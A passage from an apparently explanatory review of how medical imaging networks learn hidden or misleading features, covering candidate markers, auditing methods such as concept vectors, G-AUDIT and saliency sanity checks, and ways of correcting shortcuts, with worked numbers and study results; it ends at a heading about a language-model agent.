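| Outcome | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
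|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 5,932 | 1.77 (1.55–2.01) |
| Death from any cause | 4,545 | 1.53 (1.39–1.68) |

A hazard ratio of 1.77 implies that if 80% of patients without contact avoid dying of their cancer for five years, about 67% of those with contact do. The individual results were consistent, and pathologists agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77 to 0.92).

All six studies were retrospective, meaning researchers looked back at patients whose treatment was over, and they did not all adjust for the same variables. With so few studies, the team could not reliably check for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. Two of the four people who did the analysis belong to the group that defined the marker, and Reitsam was a leading author of three of the six studies.

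The analysis also tested direct contact rather than the broader cluster from the network. The evidence for the cluster still comes mainly from Graz and Monza. Contact is rare in tumours that have not grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, so a negative result provides little information about early cancers.

It is also unclear whether knowing about contact would improve treatment. In a Dutch cohort, patients with contact lived longer if they received additional treatment after surgery, mostly chemotherapy. Patients without contact benefited less or not at all, but the difference in benefit between the groups was not statistically significant.

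The Augsburg group now prefers the name "tumour–adipocyte contact". Here, a plain description has worked at least as well as the kind of new word Hewitt and colleagues recommend.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

Researchers could describe the pattern they found in the colorectal case, but a study of knee radiographs found evidence of missing disease information without identifying the pattern. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) began with the fact that Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain than other patients whose radiographs look equally bad to a radiologist. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress, or the usual grading system, which dates from the 1950s, might miss something inside it.

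Researchers trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist gave. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%.

A network could also account for the racial gap in reported pain without detecting any cause of pain in the knee. If knee radiographs reveal race, as chest radiographs do, the network could predict more pain for every Black patient because Black patients reported more on average. Such a score could not be used to identify which of two Black patients had the more painful knee. However, the network's score also accounted for more of the gaps linked to income and education than the grades did. Race alone does not explain that as easily, although these groups overlap.

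Because the network was trained on reported pain, it could improve its predictions by learning sources of pain that the grades don't measure. But the study did not translate the network's score into a sign that radiologists could look for, so whatever the network detects in the knee remains unnamed.

### Differences between the left and right breast

Sometimes a familiar idea explains much of an opaque score. The network Mirai predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. Donnelly and colleagues suspected that it mostly responds to differences between the two breasts. In *AsymMirai* (2024), they kept Mirai's early layers but replaced the rest with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. The new model aligns the two, measures how much the activations differ at matching places, and bases its risk score on the largest local differences.

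The researchers tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University. The models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounted for nearly half of the variance in Mirai's scores. For cancer within one year, the AUC was 0.79 for AsymMirai and 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71, respectively.

Radiologists already compare the two breasts for asymmetry, so the feature has a name, although the computer measures it in activations that nobody has fully described. Asymmetry is linked to the disease because a cancer usually starts in one breast. Some of the cancers found within a year were probably already present in the mammogram, so part of the one-year result may reflect early detection more than future risk. The correlation also does not prove that Mirai calculates asymmetry, since other features could produce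 similar scores.

### Telling a marker from a shortcut

Several tests follow from the definition of a shortcut.

A real marker should remain predictive at other hospitals, because a link created by one hospital's equipment or habits will usually disappear elsewhere. It should also add information beyond known variables, or it may only repeat something doctors have already measured. In the University of Warwick study, for example, some biomarker predictions were little better than those based on tumour grade.

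If people can score the marker, other teams can check it without the original network. Scoring it on glass slides also rules out an artifact of the digital scanner. Risk that rises with the amount of the marker is further evidence, though a confounder can produce the same trend. The marker should also have a plausible mechanism, preferably one whose predictions researchers can test, because it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards.

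| Feature | Other sites | Adds to known variables | People can score it | Risk rises with amount | Plausible mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour near fat | Yes, in Monza | Yes | Yes, kappa 0.69 | Only when widespread | Yes, but unproven |
| Direct tumour-fat contact | Yes, in several countries | Yes | Yes, kappa 0.77–0.92 | Unknown; studies recorded only presence | Yes, but unproven |
| Knee-pain score | One US research project | Yes, beyond the radiologist's grade | No | No sign to measure | Not identified |
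| Breast asymmetry | One US hospital system | Not shown by the comparison with Mirai | A computer measures it | Built into the model | Yes |

The Graz archive also supplied an example that fails these tests. Krogue, Azizi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023). It did very well during development, but the team then noticed that it gave lower scores to slides scanned before a certain date. Staff had scanned most of the stage II tumours before the stage III ones, so the date predicted the label.

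The researchers checked the scanner settings, the image records and the slides, but never found out what had changed in the images. They had to discard the earlier scans from the training data. The network had learned an unnamed feature that no pathologist could score and that had no connection to the cancer.

Krogue and colleagues then built a new model from clusters of patches. The cluster most strongly linked to spread showed fat and inflammatory cells with a few tumour cells. The link remained in later patients from Graz after adjustment for known variables (odds ratio 1.88). In the external test at Stanford, the odds ratio was 1.31, but the interval, from 0.47 to 3.64, was too wide to confirm or rule out an effect.

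A feature can pass some of these tests without reflecting disease biology. A chest drain would predict a collapsed lung at many hospitals, add information to variables such as age and sex, and be easy for people to score. But doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so it doesn't explain the disease and can't identify untreated patients. A marker therefore also needs testing in the patients for whom doctors would use it. To test tumour-fat contact this way, researchers would score the tumours of newly diagnosed patients, record the scores before anyone knows the outcomes, and then follow the patients.

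## Finding biases that nobody thought to look for

Researchers can run such tests on a feature only after they have found it. Testing a model within subgroups, as researchers did for cancer biomarkers, works only if someone has thought of the right subgroup. Methods for finding biases range from those that require the auditor to name the cue in advance to those in which a computer groups or edits images without a list of possible cues and a person has to work out what the results mean.

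### Testing a cue that someone can name

Suppose a dermatologist suspects that a melanoma network responds to the rulers that doctors lay beside moles. She can test this with a concept activation vector, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). She collects some images with rulers and some without, records the network's activations for both sets at one layer, and fits a linear classifier, a weighted sum that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector $v$, which points at right angles to the boundary between the sets (*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, 2021).

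The computer then calculates how the melanoma total $z$ changes when the activations $h$ move a small step in the direction of $v$, and counts how often the change is positive:

$$S(x) = v \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of melanoma images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of melanoma images}}$$

If a step towards "ruler" raises the total in 150 of 200 melanoma images, the score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of the change, so a tiny increase on every image gives a score of 1. In a network's last layer, where the total is a weighted sum, the step changes the total by the same amount for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

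Chance can also produce a high score, so *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 different sets of negative examples for each concept and checked whether the scores were consistent. An early medical use of the method was also on diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. *FUTURE-AI* (2021) reports that microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, scored high for level 1 on a five-point severity scale, and they are the correct sign of that level.

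The classifier's weights can point in a misleading direction. Suppose one activation equals the presence of a ruler plus the brightness of the image, and another equals the brightness alone. The best way to detect a ruler is to subtract the second from the first, so $v = (1, -1)$. Now suppose the melanoma total is minus the second activation, so the network favours dark images. A step along $v$ lowers the second activation, which raises the total for every image and gives a score of 1. But adding a ruler changes only the first activation, so it doesn't affect the total. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, warn about distractors like brightness in this example and point to another way of estimating the direction, called a pattern-CAV.

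The greater limitation is that someone has to supply labelled examples of the concept. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* notes that these can be hard to assemble in medicine. People cannot assemble examples of a texture they have not noticed.

### Ranking everything on record

An audit of the training data starts from a list of recorded attributes instead of one suspected bias. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT ranks attributes such as age, clinic and image size before anyone trains a diagnostic network.

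An attribute $A$ is a likely shortcut if it predicts the label $Y$ and a network can read it from the image. Drenkow and colleagues call these properties utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label,

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. To measure detectability, the team trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. The published scores also include adjustments for chance and for the number of categories.

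In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of a dataset that combines skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and rulers often appear in the cancer clinic's images because doctors use them to track growing tumours. A network trained on these images can learn to associate both the cancer clinic's camera and the ruler with cancer, but someone may later use it on smartphone photos with no ruler.

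Suppose a cancer clinic and a general clinic each supply 500 images, with 400 malignant at the first and 100 at the second. Half of all the images are malignant, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing the camera, and therefore the clinic, lowers it to 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.28 bits. If rulers appear in 60% of the cancer clinic's images, whatever the diagnosis, and in none of the general clinic's, their utility is 0.12 bits. Both are easy to detect in an image, so the camera ranks first and the ruler second. A patient's insurance number might also reveal the clinic, but it would rank low because a network can't detect it from a picture of a mole.

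A network that guessed "cancer clinic" for every malignant-looking mole would be right for 80% of the images without detecting anything about the camera. To measure detectability when the disease affects how the image looks, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and the benign images.

They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, after leaving out images with missing records.

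| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width of each image were easy to predict, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same square. These dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. Skin colour was fairly easy to predict from the images but had no measurable link to the label, so it is an unlikely shortcut in this dataset. A network could still make more errors on skin colours that appear in few training images.

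A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself, so the team also estimated how much a bias of that size could hurt a network's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and trained networks on them. They then tested the networks on images where the mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities in the table, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a network can detect the mark perfectly and the mark is always misleading in the test images.

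Someone with medical knowledge has to judge each attribute near the top of the list, because a high rank does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut. A cause of the disease can also predict the label and be visible in the image.

The method can also test only attributes that somebody recorded. The attributes audited for ISIC 2019 did not include rulers. In Unberath's example, a record of the camera would at least draw attention to the difference between the clinics. But if all the images came from one clinic, the camera would be the same throughout and have a utility of zero, even though doctors might still place rulers mainly beside the moles that worried them. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified artefacts that were almost impossible to see, but the researchers had planted those artefacts and so had a record of which images contained them.

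### Several detectors side by side

Researchers can also use recorded attributes to search a trained network's representation. The software ShortKit-ML has more than 20 methods for this, and Cajas and colleagues compared 13 of them on chest radiographs from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The 13 include a linear probe, a method that sorts patients into clusters and looks for differences between them, and methods that compare a classifier's results between groups.

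On CheXpert, six to eight detectors flagged sex, depending on which network produced the representation, and six or seven flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, five or six flagged sex and five flagged age and race. These counts overstate the evidence, because three of the detectors also flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Without those three, only two of ten detectors flagged race on MIMIC-CXR.

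The best remaining evidence for race may come from the clustering method alone. A frequency-based detector was among those that tended to flag the medical data, but it always gave false alarms on artificial representations of 512 numbers. RAD-DINO, one of the networks tested on MIMIC-CXR, produces longer ones, of 768 numbers.

The detectors also disagreed, which Cajas and colleagues consider informative. Probes detected sex but missed race, which could mean that these networks store sex in a form that a weighted sum can read and race in a more scattered form. If so, someone who used only probes might wrongly conclude that a representation contains no information about race. But the test sets had only about 1,500 to 2,000 images, and for MIMIC-CXR the team merged all patients who were not White into one group. Yang and colleagues did identify Black patients using a weighted sum of CheXzero's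 activations. The missed detections may reflect the size and design of the test as much as how networks store race.

Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can also miss real differences between groups. The team ran 12 detectors on artificial data and found no false alarms when at least seven had to agree. Four of the 12 never raised an alarm in these tests, because they depend on how a network behaves during training, and three always did. The rule therefore required agreement from four of the remaining five. When the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations on the affected activations, only five of the 12 detectors raised an alarm, so the rule would have missed the difference.

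ShortKit-ML needs labels for the attributes it tests, and most of its detectors measure encoding, not reliance.

### Hiding the part that shows the disease

An auditor without a list of possible cues may still know where a disease should be visible. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used this knowledge in *Mask of Truth* to test networks on 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They made versions of each image without the lungs and versions with only the lungs, then trained a DenseNet-121 on each kind. A mask that follows the edge of the lungs leaves their outline visible, so the team also made versions with a whole rectangle blacked out.

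Networks trained and tested on radiographs without this rectangle still detected effusions with an AUC of at least 0.85. For pneumonia, a disease of the lungs, the AUC was 0.74. A model that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image contained more information than these three variables.

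That result shows what a network can learn when it has no other information. The team also tested the network trained on complete radiographs. It did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs, where its performance was close to chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate, since effusions lie outside the lung itself and the heart stays visible when a mask covers only the lungs. A radiology resident with five years of experience read some of the masked images to check how much a person could see. He found two of the 35 cases in which a condition was present but the lungs were hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The networks were probably using something that radiologists do not look for. Whatever they used did not transfer well to other hospitals. On ChestX-ray14,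 the network trained without the rectangle had an AUC of 0.58 for effusion, compared with 0.72 for the one trained on complete images.

Sourget and colleagues got a different result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly by comparing the optic disc with the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. They trained networks on photographs from Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal images, and hid either the disc or everything else.

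| Visible in training and test images | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

One would expect this from a network that uses the right part of the image, and performance alone gave no sign of a shortcut. The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. Even the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. The network apparently used the size of the disc, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

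The test enlarged only the window around the disc, and the network had been trained only on discs cut out in this way. A network trained on whole photographs might not make the same mistake. Still, the result shows a gap in the method, because hiding the relevant region cannot reveal a shortcut inside it.

### Why a heat map can mark the right place for the wrong reason

A heat map seems to require no prior suspicion, since the computer marks the influential regions by itself. In networks like the CheXpert one, where each activation $h_j$ is the average of a map $m_j$, the contribution of position $p$ to the total is

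$$M(p) = w_1 m_1(p) + w_2 m_2(p) + \dots + w_{1024} m_{1024}(p)$$

and the average of $M(p)$ over all positions is the total $z$, apart from the constant $b$. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, extends this idea to other designs.

The sum of the weighted maps doesn't show which feature was active. Suppose a map that responds to fluid has a weight of 1, and a map that responds to drains has a weight of 2. If the fluid map has a value of 2 at the base of one patient's lung, and the drain map has a value of 1 at the same place in another patient, each contributes 2 to the total, so the fluid and the drain have the same colour in the heat map.

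Some methods have a more basic fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about the real classes, so a useful method should produce different heat maps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

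Plain gradients, which measure how the score changes with each pixel, and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, did not. Its pictures stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without having learned anything.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the result. A person could therefore still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values no longer matched those from the trained network.

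*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the task. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The original ranking of the methods may therefore not apply to every kind of image. Passing also shows only that a heat map depends on the network, not that an auditor can use it to find a shortcut.

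### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that second question in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset, the tag appeared on every hand radiograph of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

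When the researchers knew the cue and chose images that contained it, heat maps and concept activation vectors could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. The team then imitated an auditor who does not know the cue by comparing explanations from both kinds of network on ordinary images without any tag. No method could conclusively tell the networks apart. Heat maps also produced false alarms, highlighting planted cues for networks that did not rely on them.

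The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Some participants were warned about possible misleading cues. Each saw heat maps, concept scores, a list of the most influential training images or only the network's predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the problem unless they had been warned. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues.

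*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A computer may be able to distinguish a faulty network's explanations from a sound network's, but a hospital that buys a network has no sound copy to compare it with.

The heat maps in *Mask of Truth* show the same problem. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding parts of an image. For an enlarged heart, the maps marked both the heart and a pacemaker, which anyone can recognise and question. On images without lungs, they marked places near the edge, and the team could see no reason why those places would affect the network's output. The researchers add that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss a cue such as scanner noise, which covers the whole image.

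### Sorting explanations into groups

Comparing many explanations can reveal patterns that a single explanation does not. Pahde and colleagues reviewed methods that do this and tested them on skin images, pictures from inside the digestive tract, chest radiographs and electrical recordings of the heart. Most of the methods begin with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's score among the units of each layer in turn, working back from the output to the pixels.

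Suppose three units respond to uneven colour, a ragged border and a ruler. In two melanoma images, their contributions to the score are (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), and in a third they are (0, 1, 4). The first two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the first and third have a similarity of only 0.13. A computer that groups images by similarity would put the third in a different group, without anyone having to specify rulers in advance. A person then looks at the images in each group and decides what they share.

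The team tried this on melanoma images with a ResNet50, a common convolutional network. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to some images. Grouping by pixel-level heat maps revealed the circle, which always appears in the same place, but not the rulers, which can lie anywhere. Grouping by the contributions of units in a later layer revealed both.

The researchers also grouped the units instead of the images. One method, called DORA, compares units by how they respond to the images that most strongly activate the other units, and another compares how much they contribute to the same predictions. Unusual groups of units responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. For future work, Pahde and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, which would replace the units in such an analysis with dictionary entries.

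An unusual group is not always a mistake, since a network may use a valid sign that few patients have. A shortcut can also be too common to look unusual. If 90% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, the images without one will stand out. Pahde and colleagues had this problem with a timestamp they had added to the digestive-tract images and with noise in the heart recordings. For such cases, they recommend also describing and checking the typical ways a network reaches its answer. No single method was best at detecting all the artefacts. Unusually bright radiographs, for example, were hard to recognise by grouping units but easy to find by grouping images.

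### From a few examples to a correction

Once someone has recognised a few images with a ruler, a computer can help to find the rest. Pahde and colleagues fit a concept activation vector to the first examples and rank all other images by $v \cdot h$. A person checks the top-ranked images and corrects their labels, and then the computer refits the vector. The team found rulers and pacemakers this way that earlier annotators had missed. Vectors generally worked better than the best single unit, but the choice of layer mattered, and vectors from early layers failed for pacemakers.

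The same vector can show where the artefact is. The computer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of $v$ and traces the products back to the pixels. For the black circle, this marked only the border, apparently because the networks used nothing else.

The researchers then tried four ways of making the networks ignore an artefact. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) continues training with a penalty on gradients inside the marked region. RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along the concept activation vector. P-ClArC removes the part of the activations that lies along that vector, without any training. Its reactive version does so only when the artefact seems to be present.

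The table shows the accuracy of ResNet50 networks on ordinary test images and on images with the artefact added to every class. The artefacts were the black circle for skin images, the timestamp for digestive tract images and extra brightness for radiographs.

| Correction | Skin: ordinary / altered | Digestive tract: ordinary / altered | Radiographs: ordinary / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
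| RRR | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

RR-ClArC did best on altered images from all three datasets and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on ordinary digestive-tract images by 14 percentage points, probably because the vector also contained useful information. The reactive version avoided this loss. Even RR-ClArC did not completely remove the black circle's influence. The share of relevance in the circle's region fell only from 0.55 to 0.42, although the concept score no longer showed any sensitivity to the circle.

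The researchers had planted all three artefacts, so they knew which images contained them and could create the altered test sets. Correcting for a natural cue depends on how well people have labelled it, and the table does not show how well the methods would work with incomplete labels. Experts still have to decide which groups of images or units represent a mistake, though researchers have begun to use a language-model agent to flag misleading features.

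### Changing the image until the answer changes

None of the groups above proves by itself that a network relies on what the images in that group share. A more direct test is to edit an image, for example by erasing a chest drain and nothing else, and see whether the network's score for a collapsed lung falls.

An auditor who does not suspect drains can use a generative network to make the edit. This network changes a real image until the diagnostic network's score clearly rises or falls, and it is trained to keep the result realistic and close to the original. Physicians then compare the new image, called a counterfactual image, with the original and describe the difference in their own words.

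In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues used this method to audit networks that classify skin lesions. Dermatologists who compared the images found that the networks responded to signs dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. The networks also responded to features that should not affect the diagnosis, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance has a name, but a dermatologist would have little reason to think of checking for it.

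Lang and colleagues at Google published a related method in 2024. Their generator separates the differences between images into individual attributes, so reviewers can look at one change at a time. They applied it to retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest radiographs, and asked experts from several fields to interpret the results. Some attributes were known signs of disease, and others came from circumstances unrelated to the body. A few were plausible signs that nobody had described. Confirming those would require separate studies.

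A generator learns from the same kind of data as the network it helps to audit. If most collapsed lungs in that data come with a drain, the generator may add a drain whenever it adds a collapsed lung, and physicians could not tell which change had affected the network's score. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods that limit the area of the edit. One restricts changes to a region marked by a program. The other, RadEdit, takes a written instruction, a region to change and a region to preserve. Both methods give the auditor more control but require some idea of where to look.

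A generator that made the smallest change needed to alter the model's output would often produce an adversarial example, a picture that seems identical to the original. Researchers avoid this by steering the generator towards realistic, visible changes. The method therefore works well for finding features that people can see but had not considered, but poorly for those they cannot perceive.

### How many features remain after a clean audit

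None of these methods estimates how much it has missed. Researchers can plant ten artefacts and count how many an audit finds, but the result applies only to artefacts like the planted ones. An audit that finds 90% of planted rulers and timestamps may find fewer than 90% of the cues that arise naturally.

It is hard to know how many misleading features an audit has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see, and one of their methods gives an estimate. Suppose two teams audit the same network independently. One finds ten misleading features, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight findings are also 40% of all such features, the total is 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves an estimated six undiscovered.

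The calculation assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but both teams will probably notice a ruler and miss a faint texture. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate would be the same even if there were thirty more features that neither team could perceive. Krogue and colleagues could notice the scanning-date shortcut in their lymph node network because the archive had kept the dates.

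## Stopping a model from relying on a hidden feature

A hospital that finds a misleading feature in a network can stop using the network or try to correct it. Corrections change the training data, the training objective or the network's activations. Each method needs some information about the feature, such as a label on every image or a direction in the representation. Features that nobody can recognise are therefore the hardest to correct for.

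### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing breaks the link between a cue and the label. Researchers would weight the invented hospital's 1,000 radiographs, in which drains were linked to pneumothorax, so that all four combinations of drain and disease count equally during training. The 100 radiographs that contradict the cue get a weight of 5, and the other 900 get a weight of 0.56. Drains are then equally common with and without the disease, so the best rule leaves them out and becomes $z = 2x$, where $x$ measures the line at the edge of the collapsed lung. The network then detects 84% of untreated pneumothoraces instead of 46%.

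Accuracy on the hospital's original mix of patients falls from 93% to 84%, because the drain helped identify treated patients. The uneven weights also make training noisier, since a weighted average over these 1,000 radiographs varies about as much as a plain average over 360.

Someone has to record whether each training image shows a drain. The data must also include radiographs that contradict the cue, showing a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. If every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, two of the four groups would be empty, and no choice of weights could make up for the missing images.

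### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Equal weights may not be enough if one group is harder than the others, as untreated pneumothoraces may be because many of them are small. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the highest average error of any group as low as possible:

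$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}[\,L \mid \text{group } g\,]$$

The computer measures the error $L_g$ of each group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network using the weighted errors. Suppose each of the four groups starts with a weight of 25%, $\eta$ is 1, and the average error is 0.2 in the two common groups and 1.2 in the two rare ones. After one update, each rare group has a weight of 37% and each common group 13%. Researchers normally use a much smaller $\eta$, so the weights shift gradually.

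A large network can memorise its training images. Its training error is then close to zero in every group, so the method has no worst group to improve, even if the network fails on new patients. The method therefore needs strong regularisation, which discourages memorising, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Like rebalancing, it also requires a group label for every training image and some images in every group.

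### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) studied a method that needs less computation. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged and fits a new last layer to a small, balanced set of images. In DenseNet-121, this requires fitting 1,024 weights and a constant for each label instead of millions of weights. Suppose one activation measures the line at the edge of the lung and another measures the drain. On balanced data, the drain's weight falls to zero, so the network no longer relies on the drain, although it still encodes it.

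Replacing the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned to measure the line. A new last layer cannot recover a feature if the activations contain little information about it, as may be true of the photographs that Shah and colleagues joined to digits.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a related method for chest radiographs, meant to reduce differences in performance by sex, age and race. The researchers replaced the last layer of DenseNet-121 and of ResNet-50 with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Performance became more equal across subgroups and stayed the same or improved overall. The method reduced bias at least about as well as several ways of retraining the whole network, with much less computation.

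### Removing a direction from the representation

Researchers can also remove the feature from the activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 along which the activations $h$ change when a drain is present, the computer subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Every radiograph then has a value of zero along $v$, whether or not it shows a drain. The method needs only enough examples to estimate $v$, but it can remove useful information. Suppose the direction for the edge of the collapsed lung also has a length of 1 and overlaps with $v$ by 0.6. Removing $v$ shortens it to 0.8, so the disease signal loses a fifth of its strength. One of the corrections that Pahde and colleagues tested probably had this problem.

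Adversarial training removes information without using a fixed direction. A second network learns to predict an attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the diagnostic network's representation. The diagnostic network learns to predict the disease while making the second network fail. This method requires training images labeled with the attribute.

### Penalising reliance on a direction

A penalty on reliance leaves the feature in place but discourages the network from using it. If $R$ is the ordinary training error, the new objective is

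$$\mathcal{L} = R + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2], \qquad \nu = v \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

Here $\nu$ measures how strongly the total $z$ responds to a small step along $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring $\nu$ penalises increases and decreases in $z$ alike. In the last layer, $\nu$ is $w \cdot v$, the dot product of the weights and the direction.

This penalty can work even when no training image contradicts the cue. In the earlier example of underspecification, a known sign and a texture shared a total weight of 2, and every split gave the same error $R$. If a drain replaces the texture, the penalty is $\lambda w_{\text{drain}}^2$, so the error plus the penalty is lowest when the sign has a weight of 2 and the drain has a weight of 0.

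Fel and colleagues compare several versions of $\nu$. One multiplies the derivative by $v \cdot h$, which gives the most weight to images in which the feature is strong. Another replaces an image's value along $v$ with the value from a different image and measures how much $z$ changes.

They tested these penalties on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In their version, the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training pictures. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while the penalties gave between 93% and 97.7%. They estimated the direction for the background from pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Doctors can rarely obtain such pairs, because they cannot X-ray the same patient at the same moment with and without a drain.

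The choice of direction strongly affected worst-group accuracy. With a frozen network, accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the average difference between water and land backgrounds, but only about 80% when it came from a classifier trained to detect the background. Pahde and colleagues warn of the same problem with concept activation vectors.

Some penalties act on regions of the image instead of directions. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, add up the heat map's values inside and outside the lungs and penalise the network if the outside total is larger. In separate copies of the image, they also blur the lungs, shuffle 16 tiles of them and halve their brightness, and measure how far each change lowers the network's score. A second penalty, the sum of the squared differences between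 these three falls and their average, trains the network not to depend on just one of texture, shape and brightness. Falls of 3, 0 and 0 give a penalty of 6, while falls of 1, 1 and 1 give none.

The two penalties raised DenseNet-121's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, from 0.899 to 0.931. In an earlier version, *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network to tell heat maps from lung outlines, and trained the classifier to produce heat maps that the second network misclassified as outlines.

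Both methods need an outline of the lungs for every training image but no description of the cue. However, they cannot stop a network from relying on a drain that crosses the lung, and they could discourage it from using the signs of an effusion, which lies outside the lung. The F1 scores were also measured on images from the same public collection as the training images. The team added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before dividing the images into two halves, so the test was too easy if copies of one radiograph ended up in both.

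A feature that researchers have penalised or removed may persist in the representation in another form.

### A chest-drain test with a language-model agent

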